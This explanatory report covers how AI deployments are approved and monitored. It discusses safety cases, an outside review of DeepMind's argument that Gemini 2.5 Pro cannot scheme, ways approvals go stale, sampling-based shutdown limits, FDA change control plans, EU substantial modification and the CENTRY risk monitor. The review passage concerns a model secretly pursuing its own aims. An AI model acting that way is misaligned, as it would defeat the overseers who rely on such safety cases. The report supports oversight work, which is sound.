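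A case can also support a claim that testing alone could not. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example about a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. To show this by trial alone, with 95% confidence, RobotCorp would need about 30,000 three-month periods without such harm, or some 7,500 years of operation. The case therefore has to rely on other things, such as limits on what the agent can do. Managers use the case to decide whether to fund more work. At this stage, the case supports only the conclusion that the company could later claim the agent is safe, if it builds the planned controls and they perform as intended.

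A skilful writer can make a poor assurance case sound convincing, and the writer usually works for the developer. An outside review of a case from Google DeepMind shows how much a second reader can find. DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It reasoned that a model would need both an awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert to do this, and that Gemini lacked at least one.

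*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers worked on DeepMind's safety case for about a day a week over three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and for setting out its argument unusually clearly. But they found that it did not define "severe harm" or say how long its conclusion would remain valid. It covered "internal deployment", which could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

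The reviewers also challenged the central argument with two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send millions of unintended orders within 45 minutes and lose more than $460 million. Neither accident involved stealth. The CrowdStrike example is good because it suggests that a single harmful change can get through ordinary checks and do enormous damage. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

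This review could not have stopped the model's release because the reviewers had no authority over DeepMind and published their findings long afterward. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in its decision to deploy. The work took about four person-months, which is reasonable for a model with millions of users but far too much for every product a hospital buys. For the sepsis alert, a hospital could write a two-page case and have a doctor from another department spend a day trying to refute it.

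### Which of these have been tried?

None of the scoring proposals reports results from a live deployment decision. Alsayed used an existing set of photographs, Muhammad and colleagues assumed a chatbot, and Saparning reports no test. Srivastava uses an invented customer-refund agent as an example and says that nobody has validated the method. *ARC* offers only its illustrative robot example. Huang and colleagues analysed real projects, but they entered the stronger safeguards by hand and did not study whether anyone released or withheld software as a result.

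Assurance cases have a much longer record, and California's driverless-car permits already depend partly on them.

The National Health Service in England has two clinical safety standards that require a safety case, one from the maker of a digital product and one from the organisation that uses it. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* used freedom of information requests to measure compliance. The study covered 14,747 deployments of digital products at 204 organisations, and most of the products were probably not AI. Among the deployments with enough information, 17% had both of the required risk assessments and 70% had neither, although all of the products were already in use.

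## What happens to permission when the system or its use changes?

A test result or safety case describes a system as it was when somebody examined it, with particular users and a particular purpose. Hospital A might switch on its sepsis alert in January after a careful trial. By December the patients, the software and the nurses' habits may have changed, but the approval file will still contain January's results.

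### Four ways for an approval to go out of date

| Change | Example | What the deployer can observe | What it needs the provider to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the data | The hospital starts treating more cancer patients | Its patient mix, the number of warnings and, later, the missed cases | Which patients the vendor tested the alert on, with results for each group |
| Vendor update | The vendor retrains the model | A sudden change in the warnings | The date of the update, what it alters, and results for both versions on the same cases |
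| New use or user group | A manager turns the alert on in the maternity unit | Which wards and staff have access | The intended use and the limits of the vendor's tests |
| New tools or autonomy | An AI agent that could read benefit files can now change payments | The permissions on its account and a log of its actions | Any tools the vendor adds or switches on by default, and how it tested them |

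Data can shift without anyone deciding to change it, so no one announces the shift. Suppose a nearby cancer centre closes, and the share of Hospital A's sepsis cases that occur in cancer patients rises from 20% to 40%. The alert still catches 75% of cases in those patients and 94% in others, but its overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 86%. The hospital could predict this drop from its admission records if it had tested the alert on the two groups separately.

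Vendor updates are harder to track. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that NIST held in 2025 and on a review of 87 papers. One workshop participant described difficulty "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" and checking new features against policy before using them. Others complained that they could not see how outside applications used their data.

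An update to one AI system can also make another, unchanged system fail. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a hospital with several AI systems from different vendors. One system rates patients' risk before surgery. Another monitors them afterwards and uses that rating to set its alarm limits, which are looser for low-risk patients. If the first vendor recalibrates its model, the ratings may become more accurate for elderly patients but no longer fit the second system's alarm limits, so the second system could miss patients who are getting worse. Each vendor might truthfully report that its own product works. Only the hospital is likely to know that the two are connected, so it should retest the second whenever the first changes.

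A new use is the easiest change for a deployer to control if its IT department manages access, but staff can use AI tools through personal accounts. They can also gradually start using an approved tool for a new purpose. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant, and HR staff start using it to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates.

An agent can do more harm at the same error rate when it is allowed to do more. Suppose a welfare office's assistant misreads 1% of files. If it only drafts letters, a clerk may catch the mistakes, but if it can change payments, the same mistakes lead to wrong payments. An approval for an agent should therefore list the tools it may use and the actions it may take alone, and the office can enforce much of that list through the permissions on the agent's account. NIST's proposed security overlays for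 agents could help with such controls. But Rao and colleagues note that methods of identifying agents and tracing their actions are still immature, and that an agent may produce different results when it repeats a task.

### How a measurement leads to a shutdown

Participants in NIST's workshops said it was unclear what to monitor, and also "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, from whether the system still works to its large-scale effects, but their aim is to describe the problems, and they do not propose limits for stopping a system. Manage 2.4 in NIST's framework asks for a way to deactivate a system and for people who know that the job is theirs. A working plan needs somewhat more. For the welfare office's chatbot, it might look like this:

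| Part of the plan | The office's choice |
|---|---|
| Signal | Wrong answers in a random sample of the past week's conversations |
| Limit | A number of errors fixed before launch |
| Responder | The head of claims, or a named deputy |
| Deadline | The chatbot is off by 5 p.m. on the day the result arrives |
| Fallback | Clerks answer questions by phone |

Sample size matters a great deal. Suppose the chatbot answers 2,000 people a week and normally gives 2% of them a wrong answer. A vendor update then raises the error rate to 6%, adding 80 wrong answers a week. The office doesn't know the rate has changed and sees only its sample. Each stop limit in the table would shut down a normally working chatbot in about 0.3% of weeks, or once every six to eight years.

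| Answers checked each week | Stop limit | Chance of stopping in any one week after the update | Average time to stop | Extra wrong answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 errors (10%) | 18% | 5.6 weeks | About 450 |
| 200 | 11 errors (5.5%) | 66% | 1.5 weeks | About 120 |
| 500 | 20 errors (4%) | 98% | 1 week | About 80 |

The error rate has tripled, but the average sample of 50 checks contains only three errors, two short of the limit. The chatbot has about a one-in-five chance of still running after eight weeks. The office could lower the limit to four errors, which would halve the average delay to 2.8 weeks, but it would also shut down a working chatbot about once a year.

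At five minutes each, checking 500 answers takes about 42 hours and checking 50 takes about four. An office that knows when an update is coming can check 500 in the first week after it and then go back to 50. Without notice from the vendor, the office has to check large samples every week or accept slow detection.

Even if Hospital A checked every case, it would be slow to detect a change in the sepsis alert's performance. It has only about four cases of sepsis a week, so the weekly miss rate would vary widely even if nothing had changed. The hospital could add up missed cases over several months and also track the number of warnings, which could show a problem sooner. The alert normally gives about 21 warnings a week, and a fall to ten would be worth investigating at once. The hospital would have to count nurses' own checks separately, because the number of warnings would not show whether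 nurses had stopped making them. Rao and colleagues call this human factors monitoring and suggest that researchers may have neglected it.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

By the time an error rate has risen, some people have already been harmed. The FDA offers medical device manufacturers another route for planned changes, the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for these plans in December 2022. A manufacturer with such a plan does not have to apply again for each change the plan covers, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The FDA's current guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is not binding, and the plans are optional.

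A plan has three parts, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The vendor of the sepsis alert might write:

- **Description of modifications:** once a year, the vendor will retrain the model on recent records from adult general wards.
- **Modification protocol:** the new version must catch at least 88% of sepsis cases overall and at least 75% in cancer patients, with no more than five false alarms per true one, on records from hospitals that did not supply training data.
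- **Impact assessment:** retraining could improve results for most patients and worsen them for a small group, so the protocol sets a separate limit for cancer patients.

The figures are invented, but the FDA does expect the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria beforehand. A plan can cover both updates that staff install and a model that keeps learning automatically.

According to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the plans, the vendor can later release an update and keep a record of it if the plan describes the change and the vendor has followed the plan's methods and met its performance criteria. Otherwise, the vendor has to check whether the ordinary rules require a new submission, which they usually will for a change this significant.

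| What the vendor wants to do | What follows |
|---|---|
| Release a retrained model that meets every criterion | No new submission |
| Release one that catches only 70% of cases in cancer patients | Probably a new submission, because it fails a criterion |
| Offer the alert for children | Probably a new submission, because the plan covers adults |
| Lower the 75% limit in the plan | Generally a new submission to change the plan |

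The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that manufacturers must carry out updates exactly as the plan specifies. A manufacturer that departs from its plan is generally selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

This is a much better way to handle updates than most organisations have. The vendor sets the pass mark before the new model exists, an outside authority can reject that mark if it is too weak, and a failed test has a consequence. A competitor that seeks clearance by comparison must also compare its device with the version the FDA originally authorised, before any changes under the plan, so an unreviewed update can't become the standard for other products.

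But the manufacturer runs the later tests itself, and the FDA does not review each update before release. Each update is also tested on the vendor's data, so it could meet the criteria and still do worse at Hospital A. The FDA recommends that the labelling tell users that a device has a plan and that updates may change its performance, though manufacturers can leave out trade secrets. A hospital would be wise to require more in its contract, such as two weeks' notice of each update and a chance to run the new version silently alongside the old one.

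### When a change creates a new system in EU law

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea, called substantial modification. A change made after launch is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The modified system is then treated as new and needs a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, this does not apply to changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. According to EU guidance on product rules cited by Schnurr, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

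Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the provider. In Schnurr's main example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance records and adds analysis of candidates' videos. The retailer has probably made a substantial modification, so it would take on the provider's duty to assess the system.

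Schnurr then describes smaller changes that are much harder to classify:

- the retailer uses the system for all its job openings;
- it periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and performance may shift slightly across demographic groups;
- it lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provides;
- the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model, and accuracy changes significantly.

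A provider may avoid later assessments by covering a wide range of possible changes in its first one, which Schnurr calls a strategic choice. The FDA has to accept each planned modification before it authorises the plan, but in the EU the provider of a recruitment system carries out the original assessment itself. It could write a broad plan and then decide that its own update falls within it, and any objection from an authority would come only later. Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office publish examples of changes that do and do not require a new assessment, with numerical thresholds where feasible.

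General-purpose assistants fit this scheme badly, because many have no original assessment to compare a change with. The question is whether somebody has given the assistant a high-risk purpose. A company that builds an agent to sift CVs has clearly done so and becomes a provider, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). Under the European Commission's guidelines, human involvement does not affect this classification. The US Office of Personnel Management takes the opposite approach to human review in hiring.

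It is less clear what happens when HR staff merely use an assistant to compare candidates, or when a vendor's update lets an agent take on such work without being asked. Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. The concern is reasonable, but the think tank that published the paper received support or input for the series from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which might benefit from a higher threshold. A deployer can avoid much of the uncertainty by forbidding particular uses and blocking the tools that enable them.

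### CENTRY: estimating risk from behaviour

Both regimes compare a changed system with an earlier approval. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose estimating risk continually instead, using only what goes into a system and what comes out. Their monitor does not need to see inside the vendor's model. It attributes risk to three sources, namely data (D), hardware (H) and the model itself (M), and each has a budget B that its risk R should not exceed. The goal is to choose interventions so that

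Pr(R_D ≤ B_D, R_H ≤ B_H and R_M ≤ B_M throughout the next T steps) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the chance of a breach that the organisation will accept.

The monitor repeatedly predicts the system's next interaction, measures how surprising the real one was, infers which source of risk might explain it, selects an intervention and updates its own model. Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. The assistant usually answers cautiously, so the monitor assigns only a 4% probability to a confident answer that neither cites a source nor advises review. Such an answer has a surprise of −ln(0.04) = 3.22, which is above the threshold of 2.5, so the monitor flags it for investigation.

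The decision to intervene depends on a separate risk rating. The monitor treats the risk from data as a hidden quantity with an estimated mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The rating is the probability that this quantity is above zero, which is Φ(0.50/0.25) = 0.977, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ratings for hardware and the model are 0.011 and 0.036. The data rating exceeds both its limit of 0.3 and the 0.9 threshold for the strongest response, so the monitor disables a source of doubtful quality and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer. It then forecasts that the rating will fall to 0.02.

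Banerjee and Raju chose these figures for illustration and say that nobody has yet validated the method experimentally. The jump to 0.977 after one odd answer needs particular scrutiny. Suppose a fault tripled the share of such answers from 4% to 12%. If the probability of a fault was 1% beforehand, a single odd answer would raise it to only about 3%. The rest of the monitor's confidence would have to come from training on past cases in which investigators had established the cause, and few organisations have many of those.

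Surprise also differs from harm, as Banerjee and Raju acknowledge. If a sepsis alert has always missed a quarter of cases in cancer patients, the monitor would not register surprise when it kept missing them at that rate. Banerjee and Raju's mathematical guarantees depend on well-calibrated risk estimates and on interventions that work. If no available intervention can keep the risk within budget, the main safety guarantee does not apply, just when a hospital would most need to switch the system off. A hospital that bought its assistant may also be unable to disable one of the vendor's data sources. For now, CENTRY is a design that somebody could test, and an office with a fixed sample and a stop limit has a more dependable basis for action.

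### Who pays when a system stops

When the welfare office switches off its chatbot, clerks have to answer 2,000 more people a week. At ten minutes each, that takes about 333 hours, the work of nine or ten full-time staff. If the office moved those clerks to other jobs after the launch, the head of claims still has the authority to stop the chatbot, but too few clerks are left to handle the extra work.

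If the chatbot were turned off, the head of claims would also face long queues and complaints the same afternoon. Leaving it on harms the claimants who get wrong answers, some of whom will never find out that they were entitled to a payment. The vendor may be paid in either case. Rao and colleagues list competitive pressure, administrative burden and the cost of staff and computing among the barriers to monitoring, and a manager under these pressures could easily ask for one more week of data before turning the chatbot off.

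Waiting is sometimes right, because switching off a chatbot that works normally also harms claimants. Suppose the clerks give wrong answers in 3% of conversations. Switching off a faulty chatbot would cut wrong answers from 120 a week to 60, but switching off one that works normally would raise them from 40 to 60. The office should estimate both effects before launch, before anyone has a decision to defend.

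Most deployers have to act against their own short-term interests to suspend a system, including those with a duty under EU law to suspend a dangerous one. California's DMV did not have this conflict when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, because it had no fare revenue to lose. Deployers can make suspension easier by keeping enough trained staff for the fallback, rehearsing a shutdown a few times a year, and negotiating a contract that requires the vendor to refund its fees if its own update causes the stop.

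An organisation can also change what happens if the responder does nothing. The chatbot could switch off automatically at the deadline unless the head of claims gives a signed reason to keep it running. Under ongoing authorization of federal systems, a complacent official can let a system continue by doing nothing. Automatic shutdown suits the welfare office, where switching off by mistake usually means a longer queue. It could be dangerous in a hospital if nurses have stopped checking patients by hand, so Hospital A should have them restart those checks before it switches the alert off.
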